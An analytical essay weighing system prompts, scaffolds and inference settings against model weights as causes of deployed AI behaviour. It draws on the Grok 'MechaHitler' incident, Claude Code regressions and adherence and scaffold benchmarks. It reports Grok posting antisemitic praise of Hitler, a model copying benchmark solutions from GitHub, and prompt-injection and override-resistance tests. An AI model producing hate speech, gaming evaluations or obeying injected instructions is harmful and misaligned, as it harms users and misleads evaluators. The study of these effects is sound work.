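xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies publicly to users on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that feeds instructions to the bot. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes when users hadn't asked for such content. xAI paused its replies that evening.

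Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update, live for 16 hours, had brought back outdated instructions. xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones were responsible for the behaviour. They blamed three passages: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

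None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews. According to xAI, they led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its "core values" and to reinforce views users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech. The harmful context therefore included both xAI's instructions and X users' posts.

Grok had also gone wrong after an earlier prompt change, in May 2025, when it briefly kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" made to the prompt at 3:15 a.m., according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. The company promised checks to stop anyone changing Grok's prompts without review. After the July posts, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, included lawmakers' questions about what had happened to those checks.

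### Would another model have done the same?

xAI blamed the July posts on the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. As an explanation of the timing, this is convincing. The trouble began within hours of the update, and the ablations pointed to particular lines. The recovery is weaker evidence, because xAI removed the old instructions and "refactored the entire system" together. The ablations are also xAI's own, and its statement gives no rates.

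But the timing doesn't show whether the weights mattered too. Suppose Grok wrote extremist replies to 0 per cent of a set of test threads without the three lines and to 6 per cent with them, and someone ran the same test on another company's model. If that model also went from 0 to 6 per cent, the lines would account for all the variation. If it stayed at 0, the model, the lines and their interaction would each account for a third. xAI's engineers would have seen the same thing in both cases, since they were looking only at Grok.

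Musk suggested that the model was part of the problem. In PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, he calls Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", and elsewhere he blames "a system prompt regression". Training could have made Grok too compliant. Prompts and training can cause bad behaviour together, as Dubiński and colleagues showed when they found harmless-looking prompts that brought out bad answers only in models with the wrong fine-tuning.

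The origin claim still holds after the incident, but only in a limited form. Going by xAI's account, nobody wrote an instruction to praise Hitler, but a person wrote the lines that drew out the praise. Without those lines, users would probably have seen much less of it.

xAI did not rely on the prompt alone to fix the problem. The posts came from Grok 3, according to CBS News, and in its first statement the company announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. It also mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". A filter and a prompt edit both test the repair claim, but because xAI used them at about the same time, we can't tell how well either would have worked alone.

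Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, soon had a related problem. It has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion on a subject, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) recorded that xAI responded by adding lines to the prompt that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to the instruction against searching in such cases.

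In the surname case, the offensive word came from search results, and xAI responded by changing the instructions for how the model should treat them. It is harder to tell whether the weights or the surrounding code led Grok to consult Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok had no official instruction to follow them. xAI told users that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so it evidently regarded the prompt edit as a stopgap.

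### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that it had become worse. Many of the complaints were that it seemed less intelligent or more forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the company's own software.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect on the model's work |
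|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Less working before an answer |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | Missing text in the context |
| 16 to 20 April | New length limits in the system prompt | An extra instruction in the context |

The faults also affected two related products, but not the API, through which other companies' programs call Claude directly. API customers are a rough control group, because they could use the same models during those weeks without the three faults.

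Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because Opus 4.6, its strongest model in the product at the time, sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse answers much faster. When a model reasons less, it does less computation with the same weights and has less written reasoning to draw on.

Users could switch back to high effort with a single command, and Anthropic added notices telling them so. Most kept the default. The capability was still in the weights, but in practice a setting determined whether users got it.

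The March bug came from a change meant to save money. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, so that they don't have to process the whole text again for the next message. They discard the cache after a period of inactivity, so if a user returned after more than an hour, the servers would have to reprocess everything. Engineers decided to delete the old reasoning at that point to shorten the text.

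The deletion should have happened once, but it happened on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the reasoning from the current turn disappeared too. Claude's edits stayed in the conversation without the reasoning behind them. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made the stored copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

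In the notation p_θ(y | context), the weights θ stayed the same and the context lost part of its text. DeepSeek's older software similarly deleted the model's reasoning at each new user message, but on purpose. Claude Code's engineers had planned for the model to keep its reasoning, so the rest of the product depended on it.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it hard to reproduce, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They later had two of their models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it.

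The April change was meant to correct a tendency in Opus 4.7's weights to be wordier than Opus 4.6. Anthropic addressed this with training, prompting and interface changes. A new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic released the line with the new model after several weeks of internal tests showed no visible harm.

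When complaints continued, the engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, possibly because a model's remarks between tool calls are also part of its reasoning, so limiting them leaves less in the context for later steps to use.

It is easy to miss a drop of this size, or to mistake random variation for one. Anthropic does not name the evaluation or give the number of runs. If its results varied as much between runs as those of Bjarnason and colleagues (a standard deviation of 1.5 points), Anthropic would need four complete runs of each version to detect a 3-point difference. Running many evaluations also makes it more likely that one score will drop by chance. Both models' scores dropped, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

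All three changes show that a product can get worse for users while the weights stay the same. They don't show that prompts and settings matter more than weights in general, because Anthropic did not compare the size of these effects with the difference between two models. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it advises developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model.

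### Do prompts matter as much as the model?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* states that system prompts "have been shown to shape agent behaviour as much as the underlying model". It cites a blog post rather than a controlled study. In that post, *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig (2026), writing with Srihari Sriraman, compares the system prompts of six coding agents and then swaps some of them.

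In a published example, two copies of Claude Code ran Opus 4.5 on problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. One had Claude Code's usual system prompt and the other had the prompt from OpenAI's Codex. Across many problems, the agent with the Codex prompt read the documentation and tried to understand everything before writing the code in one pass, while the agent with the usual prompt tried something, saw what broke and fixed it.

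Every combination of prompt and model solved the problems in the subset, so the prompts changed how the agents worked but not whether they succeeded. Prompts might affect success on harder problems, where a bad approach would do more harm. The post also gives no measure of how much the workflow varied between models under one prompt, so no number supports the phrase "as much as". Breunig concludes that the model limits how well the agent can perform and the prompt determines whether it reaches that limit.

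The prompts also contain evidence about the weights. Several companies tell their agents, sometimes in capital letters, to avoid needless comments in code and to use tools in parallel. Breunig calls this "fighting the weights". Public code is full of comments, and the training examples for agents probably mostly show tools called one at a time. If companies keep writing the same corrections for different models, those models probably learned similar habits. The Codex prompt can change Opus 4.5's workflow, but much of any such prompt may be there to counteract habits learned in training.

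Studies that run several models with several prompts on the same task give better evidence. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give away. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had language models play this game with different system prompts, amounts and units. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually made little difference, except with Mixtral. The longer prompt that DeepSeek uses made DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT much more generous. Claude's split hardly changed under any prompt.

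The effect of a prompt depended on the model, as it did with the weather ban. The game is also unusual because it has no user who wants anything, so a prompt may influence the answer more than it would in ordinary work.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures whether AI assistants help people keep control of their own decisions. The paper repeats its tests without a system prompt and with several others, including an "autonomy" prompt that asked models not to take over important decisions, manipulate values or encourage dependence. Scores rose or fell depending on the prompt, but the leading models stayed ahead of the rest, while models in the middle changed places.

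We would expect this if a prompt's effect depends on the model but the gaps between some models are large. The autonomy prompt also contains a direct instruction to behave in ways the benchmark rewards, so a high score with it shows what a model can do when instructed, not what it does by default.

Comparisons made while a product is in use are less informative. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial of a career-reflection chatbot in which the team kept the same model but rewrote its system prompt between two studies. The original prompt required one question at a time and at least fifteen responses per session. Participants found the chatbot repetitive, so the new prompt cast it as a "conversation partner" with much looser rules. But different people took part in the second study, so any change in the chatbot's behaviour could have come from the new participants rather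 than the new prompt.

### How often do models obey the system prompt?

A system prompt can change behaviour only if the model follows it, which is hardest when the user wants something else. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security.

The test has 499 scenarios of this kind. A system prompt might forbid the word "example", and the user might ask the model to say it or ask for "a couple of examples" without mentioning the rule. Other rules restrict the topic, the format, the information the model may reveal or the tools it may use. The researchers ran every scenario five times with each model and used software checks and language-model judges to decide whether the model followed the rule.

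On average, the models followed an instruction 84.6 per cent of the time when the user opposed it. They succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time on similar tasks without a conflict, so the user's opposition lowered the rate by about 12 percentage points. Models obeyed limits on topic and opinion 93.8 per cent of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5 per cent of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2 per cent of the time.

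The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The researchers wrote 99 of the scenarios in three versions. The plain version only stated the rule. The reinforced version also told the model to ignore attempts to override it and ruled out tricks such as encoding the forbidden text. The scripted version added a refusal the model had to give.

| Model | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Scripted refusal |
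|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

To pass in the last column, a model had to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so DeepSeek's low score there doesn't mean it broke the original rule more often. The columns for the plain and reinforced rules are directly comparable.

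McCauley and colleagues publish these scores for 12 of the models, which is enough for a rough analysis of variance. Across the plain and reinforced versions, the model accounts for 67 per cent of the variation, the wording for 22 per cent and the interaction between them for 11 per cent. Without Qwen, which scored far below the others, the figures are 56, 31 and 13 per cent.

That result may not support the dominance claim, because both versions of the prompt contain the rule. If the comparison had included a system prompt without the rule, most models would probably have done what the user asked, and the prompt's share would have been much larger. The weights may account for most of the difference in how well models obey a rule once the prompt has supplied it.

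The same benchmark also tested a different kind of conflict, where the unwanted instruction is hidden in text that a tool returns. A warning in the system prompt helped some models far more than others. Grok 4.20, a later model than the ones in the 2025 incidents, resisted these instructions 31.0 per cent of the time with no warning and 88.9 per cent with a detailed one. For Qwen 3 235B-A22B, the figures were 5.4 and 5.5 per cent. An operator could largely fix this fault in Grok with a paragraph of text, which counts against the repair claim. The same paragraph would do almost nothing for Qwen, so the operator would need another prompt, a filter or different weights.

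The rates also apply to a single message. If a user tried five times, and the rule had an independent 84.6 per cent chance of holding each time, at least one attempt would break it 57 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that firmly keeps a rule will tend to keep it again, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if repeated pressure makes the model less likely to keep the rule.

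Training can give system prompts priority over users, but models also respond to other cues. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier research in which claims of authority or expertise influenced models more than the official priority of system prompts over users. Greater obedience to system prompts is not always safer, because a perfectly obedient model would have followed the three lines in Grok's system prompt.

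According to *Safety Under Scaffolding*, current model APIs have one system prompt slot, which has to hold both safety instructions and the directions that make a scaffold work. In a small feasibility test with GPT-5.2, a restrictive safety prompt from a benchmark stopped one scaffold from working as intended in all ten cases, although neither the weights nor the scaffold's code had changed.

### What happens in long conversations?

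Most of the context in a long conversation comes from the user's messages and the model's replies. The system prompt stays the same but becomes a smaller part of it.

*IHDec* (2026) tested a model with data from *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of conflicts between system prompts and other text. Unlike ordinary models, this one had special inputs that marked where each piece of text came from. Even so, it followed the system prompt less when the user contradicted the prompt, less still when the conversation had several turns, and least when users had contradicted the prompt twice. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, and the earlier turns had reinforced the format the user wanted.

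Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured the decline over much longer conversations. They collected instructions that people had given to real chatbots, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". They then simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and tested 11 models. The instructions came from the user instead of a system prompt, and the tests show how well they last when nobody argues against them.

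| When the instructions came | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One instruction at the start | 26% |
| Three instructions at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% |

A turn counted as accurate only if the reply satisfied every instruction then in force, which partly explains why accuracy fell more with several instructions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did much better than average. Its accuracy fell by at most 12 per cent with a single instruction or the random mix, but by 40 per cent when instructions accumulated.

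When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then tended to fall faster than before. The models could therefore still follow a recent instruction late in a long conversation. An operator might restore some of the lost adherence by having the software repeat the system prompt's main rules from time to time, although Canaverde and colleagues tested new instructions, not repeated ones.

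Some of the decline may come from the test itself. When a conversation outgrew a model's maximum context, the software used a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest text, so the original instruction could have disappeared before the model broke it. The judge, another language model, also wrongly marked 11.5 per cent of correct answers as violations in a check with known results. Such mistakes would lower the scores, but they would explain the fall between turn 1 and turn 50 only if they became more common late in the conversation.

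### Sampling, precision and routing

The inference code can also change behaviour when the prompt and the conversation stay the same. Temperature is the simplest example. Suppose each of 100 steps has two possible tokens, a right one with a probability of 99 per cent and a wrong one with 1 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the model has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes. At 0.5 the chance is 99 per cent, and at 2 it is less than 0.01 per cent.

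A lower temperature does not always give better results, because the most probable token is sometimes wrong. DeepSWE-preview, the programming model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved far fewer tasks at temperature 0 than at its recommended setting. Changing the temperature does not change the function that the weights define, since the network computes the same probabilities for a given input before the temperature is applied.

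To save memory, companies often store weights with fewer digits than they had during training, a process called quantization. A weight of 0.137 might become 0.14 or 0.125. Strictly speaking, the rounded numbers are a new set of weights, so it is less clear that quantization changes only the settings. Most of the rounding errors are tiny, but like the rounding differences between servers, they can change an agent's later steps. Canaverde and colleagues tested 8-bit versions of the two largest Qwen models, so the scores might differ slightly from those of the originals.

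Routing is the choice of which model or server handles a request. If a company's software sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, a change to the routing rule can switch a user to a model with different weights under the same product name. The company has changed only code, but the user's answers differ because of the weights. A researcher who treated the product as one model would attribute the whole effect to the code.

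Anthropic had routing and sampling problems in August and September 2025, before the Claude Code faults. That September, it publicly described three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for a much longer context. Another corrupted the output, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third was an error in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and it sometimes excluded the most probable token from selection. Neither changing the system prompt nor inspecting the weights would have revealed the compiler error.

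## How much does agent software change what a model can do?

Editing a system prompt changes only the text a model reads. Replacing a scaffold can also change the agent's tools, its memory, the rules for retrying a failed step and when it stops, so we might expect it to have larger effects. Some researchers have found that the same model solves twice as many tasks in one scaffold as in another. Others have tested capable models on hundreds of tasks and found almost no difference between scaffolds.

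These studies' results are relevant to the dominance claim, that differences in deployed behaviour come mostly from differences in weights. The studies measure behaviour as success at a task, and some also measure the cost of that success.

### Where researchers found large effects

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, runs the same models in more than one scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for repairing software, and 34 per cent in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, solved 46 per cent in SWE-Agent and 12 per cent in the general-purpose scaffold, where o4-mini also scored nearly 48 points lower. Zhang and colleagues cite these figures in arguing that, on long tasks and among models of comparable ability, the scaffold often matters more than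 the model.

The choice of model still mattered a good deal. Sonnet scored 22 points higher than GPT-5 in both scaffolds, and changing the scaffold lowered each model's score by 34 points. In an analysis of variance of those four scores, the scaffold accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation, the model for about 30 per cent and their interaction for none.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three scaffolds they wrote. The minimal scaffold had wordy tool descriptions and no way to shorten the context, retry a failed call or check a result. The improved one kept the relevant parts of the context and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

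Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5 to 65.5 per cent and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. Two models changed order between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons, but chance could explain much of that. If the noise resembles what Bjarnason and colleagues measured, an average of two runs on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, as large as many of the gaps between these models.

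In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined price as well as accuracy, using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results for 18 models. The benchmark and the price of the run together accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding a term for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding a term for each model. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the price. Prices for a given level of performance have typically fallen about tenfold a year, so they equate a hundredfold gap with two years of progress in models.

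Their method probably favours scaffolds over models, though. Most of the specialist scaffolds ran on a single benchmark, so the term for such a scaffold can match its performance there exactly. Each model gets one term for all the benchmarks, even if it is good at coding and poor at browsing the web. Strong models also tend to cost more per token, so the price term may already absorb part of their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass and warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and that a different baseline would have given different results.

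Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, chose the models and scaffolds in advance and tested every combination. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require searching the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions, in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result.
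- Planner-actor-rater, in which the same model plays three roles and the rater can send work back.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56 per cent of the time with the ReAct scaffold and 84 per cent with planner-actor-rater. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by 6 points.

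The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's servers. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, and counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. But leaving them out may also have removed some of the harder questions, so the true effect could be anywhere between the two figures. ReAct also had an interactive browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. These differences may explain part of the gap.

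Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a cleaner comparison because the fault did not affect it. With the same tools, it answered 75.2 per cent of the harder questions correctly in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 86.0 per cent in the planner-then-executor scaffold. Planner-then-executor also cost less per correct answer, at $0.23 compared with $0.41.

### Where they found small ones

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR usually runs models in one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest several possible actions, other copies rate them, and the software executes the highest-rated one. Sceptics suspected that commercial scaffolds, which companies have tuned for software work, would give much longer horizons.

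A METR researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then resampled the results many times to see how often the commercial scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's allowance from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

One reason may be that people normally use these products interactively, whereas METR's tasks have no user to respond. GPT-5 in Codex still often ended by offering further help. Opus in Claude Code sometimes followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

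A non-significant result does not prove the scaffolds are equally good. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, which may use the Codex scaffold better than GPT-5 does. The researcher doubted GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still matter.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model's pass rates in any two scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

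How the agents failed also depended on the scaffold. Most failures in Goose were reasoning errors. In OpenHands-SDK the agents tended to fail at checking their work or run out of turns, and in OpenCode they idled until time ran out. Vats and Golev saw the same pattern with both models, so two scaffolds with similar pass rates can still give a user quite different problems.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the coding experiments, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They corrected or removed faulty tasks in a well-known software benchmark, then ran three open-weight models on all 642 remaining tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit.

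GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6 and 96.6 per cent of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 between 96.0 and 97.7. Only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds for these two models was statistically significant, a difference of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, solved 84.1 per cent in Pi, 89.9 in mini-swe-agent and 91.6 in OpenCode. Dan and colleagues attribute 32 per cent of the variance in results to the task, 2.7 per cent to the model and 0.3 per cent to the scaffold.

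Outside coding, Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the scaffold explained very little, in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. Wang and colleagues found a larger role for scaffolds in medical work. On average across their four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 per cent of the variance, the scaffold for 12, the interaction between the two for 12, and differences between repeated runs for 18.

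| Study | What varied | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, cited by Zhang and colleagues | Three models in two scaffolds | Software repairs | 34 to 48 points between scaffolds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three models in three scaffolds | 100 software repairs | 8.5 to 13 points between scaffolds, 2.5 to 5 between models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models, specialist and general scaffolds | Several agent benchmarks | At a given price, scaffolds explain more than models |
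| Starace | Five models in three scaffolds | 139 assistant questions | On harder questions, up to 28 points for one model, or 20 with failed attempts counted as wrong |
| Wang and colleagues | Five models in five scaffolds | 107 medical tasks | Model 58%, scaffold 12%, interaction 12% |
| METR | Two models, each in two scaffolds | Long software tasks | No significant difference |
| Vats and Golev | Two models in three scaffolds | 50 command-line tasks | 0 to 8 points, up to 40 times the tokens |
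| Dan and colleagues | Three models in three scaffolds | 642 software tasks | 0.9 to 7.5 points between scaffolds |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three models in two scaffolds | Eight scientific fields | Reasoning ability 41.4%, scaffold 1.5% |

The table leaves out several well-known figures from companies with products to sell. On a leaderboard published by Morph, a coding-tools company, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, reported raising its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8 to 66.5 per cent without changing the model. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reported that an agent's score rose from 80 to 100 per cent after it cut the agent's tools from fifteen to two. These figures may well be accurate, but companies have more reason to publish an improvement than a scaffold change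 that made no difference.

### How alike are the models?

Two of the experiments used similar tasks and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Their published averages are enough to calculate variance shares in the same way for both:

| Scores included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all nine | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| The same, without the minimal scaffold | 4% | 71% | 25% |
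| Dan and colleagues, all nine | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| The same, without Inkling | 33% | 17% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues' three models performed similarly, so the choice of model could explain little of the variation in scores. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which averaged about 8 points below the other two models. Without Inkling, the model's share falls from 80 to 33 per cent. The shares in that last row mean little in themselves, because the six remaining scores are within about 2 points of one another and each has a standard error of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points.

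Both choices of models are reasonable. Zhang and colleagues' sample is more relevant to a company choosing between this month's leading models, which are close rivals, while Dan and colleagues' better fits a company wondering whether a cheap model would do instead of an expensive one.

### How bad is the worst scaffold?

Zhang and colleagues' result also depends on including the minimal scaffold, which lacks functions that most commercial products have. Without it, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance falls from 7.8 to 3.3. METR compared scaffolds that people already used for serious work, which may partly explain why it found so little difference between them.

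A poor scaffold often prevents an agent from giving any answer. Wang and colleagues compared the scaffolds on tasks that asked for clinical calculations or for facts from a long patient history. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores differed by only 2 to 6 points between scaffolds in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, while answer rates differed by up to 54 points. With Qwen3.6-35B, the ZeroClaw scaffold reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations.

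Other losses come from software faults. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Pi and OpenCode sometimes led the agent to use a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, than the grader did. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project with the wrong version and the grader crashed.

A defender of the dominance claim could reasonably set such cases aside as bugs, since the differences between scaffolds may be small once engineers fix them. But the claim is about deployed behaviour, and a user whose agent times out gets no benefit from the ability in its weights. The objection therefore works for comparisons of well-maintained products but is weaker for software built in a hurry.

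### What counts as the scaffold?

The two scaffolds in Ríos-García and colleagues' experiment differed mainly in format. In ReAct, the model wrote its reasoning and tool requests in one stream of text. In the other, it made the requests through a structured interface. Both scaffolds had the same tools, which the researchers counted as part of the environment. Their 1.5 per cent figure therefore reflects a change in how the model requested tools and excludes any effect of giving it better ones.

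Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B in their medical experiment, where the scaffolds were complete products with their own tools and rules. On the long patient histories, it scored 36 per cent in ZeroClaw and 80 per cent in Claude Code. The two experiments used different tasks, so we can't attribute the difference between their results entirely to the choice of scaffolds, but testing a narrower range of scaffolds must have limited what Ríos-García and colleagues could find.

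Network access can matter as much as any tool. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. An experimenter who gave web access to one scaffold but not another would measure a large "scaffold effect" caused mostly by copying.

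A scaffold can do so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to collect trade-style records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. In the benchmark's original scaffold, ordinary code retried failed requests, fetched every page, cleaned the records and submitted them. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

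The researchers then handed these jobs to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. Scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The original grader had also been faulty, because it rewarded well-formed reports whether or not the data was right. But correcting the grader alone left all the models tied, because the same code was still doing these jobs for each of them. How much the weights matter on a task like this depends on how much of it a programmer has already automated.

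### What is the share a share of?

Dan and colleagues' figure of 0.3 per cent for the scaffold is not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 12 per cent, because the two are shares of different totals. Wang and colleagues analysed average scores over many tasks. Dan and colleagues analysed each success and failure, so their total includes the difference between easy and hard tasks (32 per cent) and the variation that remains from task to task and run to run (65 per cent). The model, the scaffold and their interaction make up the other 3.3 per cent. The model accounts for 80 per cent of that remainder and the scaffold for 9 per cent, as in the table of shares above.

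Even a very useful scaffold can account for a small share of the variance by this measure. Suppose every model solves 90 per cent of its tasks in scaffold S and 98 per cent in scaffold T. The overall success rate is 94 per cent, and single results have a variance of 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.0564. Each scaffold's success rate is 4 points from the average, so the variance between scaffolds is 0.04², or 0.0016. The scaffold's share is 0.0016 / 0.0564, or 2.8 per cent, although switching from S to T eliminates four-fifths of the failures.

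Scores near 100 per cent are also a problem because they leave little room for any scaffold to help. Dan and colleagues report separate results for the 51 hardest tasks. Inkling solved 21 of these in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points, compared with 7.5 on the full set. Kimi K3 solved 41 and 45, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold.

### What happens when cost counts?

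Scaffolds that reach the same accuracy can use very different numbers of tokens. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with almost the same success rate. The difference depended on the model, since GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. In the medical calculations, Gemma4-26B used about nine times as many tokens per attempt in OpenClaw as in Codex, but scored 10 per cent in OpenClaw and 9 per cent in Codex.

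METR and Gundlach and colleagues reached different results partly because they measured different things. METR measured how much its agents could do with a generous budget, while Gundlach and colleagues measured what each agent achieved for its price. By the second measure, a scaffold that reaches the same accuracy with a fortieth of the tokens is a large improvement. A strict limit on time or tokens would turn some of the difference in efficiency into a difference in accuracy, because the less efficient agent would run out before it finished.

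More activity doesn't necessarily mean better results. On GAIA's harder questions, Starace's agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct and 6.4 in planner-then-executor. After an error partway through, they still reached a correct answer 38 per cent of the time in ReAct, 51 per cent in planner-then-executor and 57 per cent in planner-actor-rater. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold.

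### When the context fills up

Wang and colleagues built a scaffold called MH-Lab in which they could switch off individual functions to separate their effects. They limited two models to 65,536 input tokens per request, well below what the models can normally take. As the context filled up, the scaffold prompted the model to summarise the older parts.

The browser tasks were the most demanding, since the agent had to move between patient records, an insurer's website and a fax portal. With summaries, Qwen3.6-35B completed 44 per cent of them. Without summaries, its context overflowed in 67 of 72 attempts and its success rate fell by 39 points. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell from 18 per cent to almost zero. On the short calculation tasks, switching off summaries changed both models' scores by about one point.

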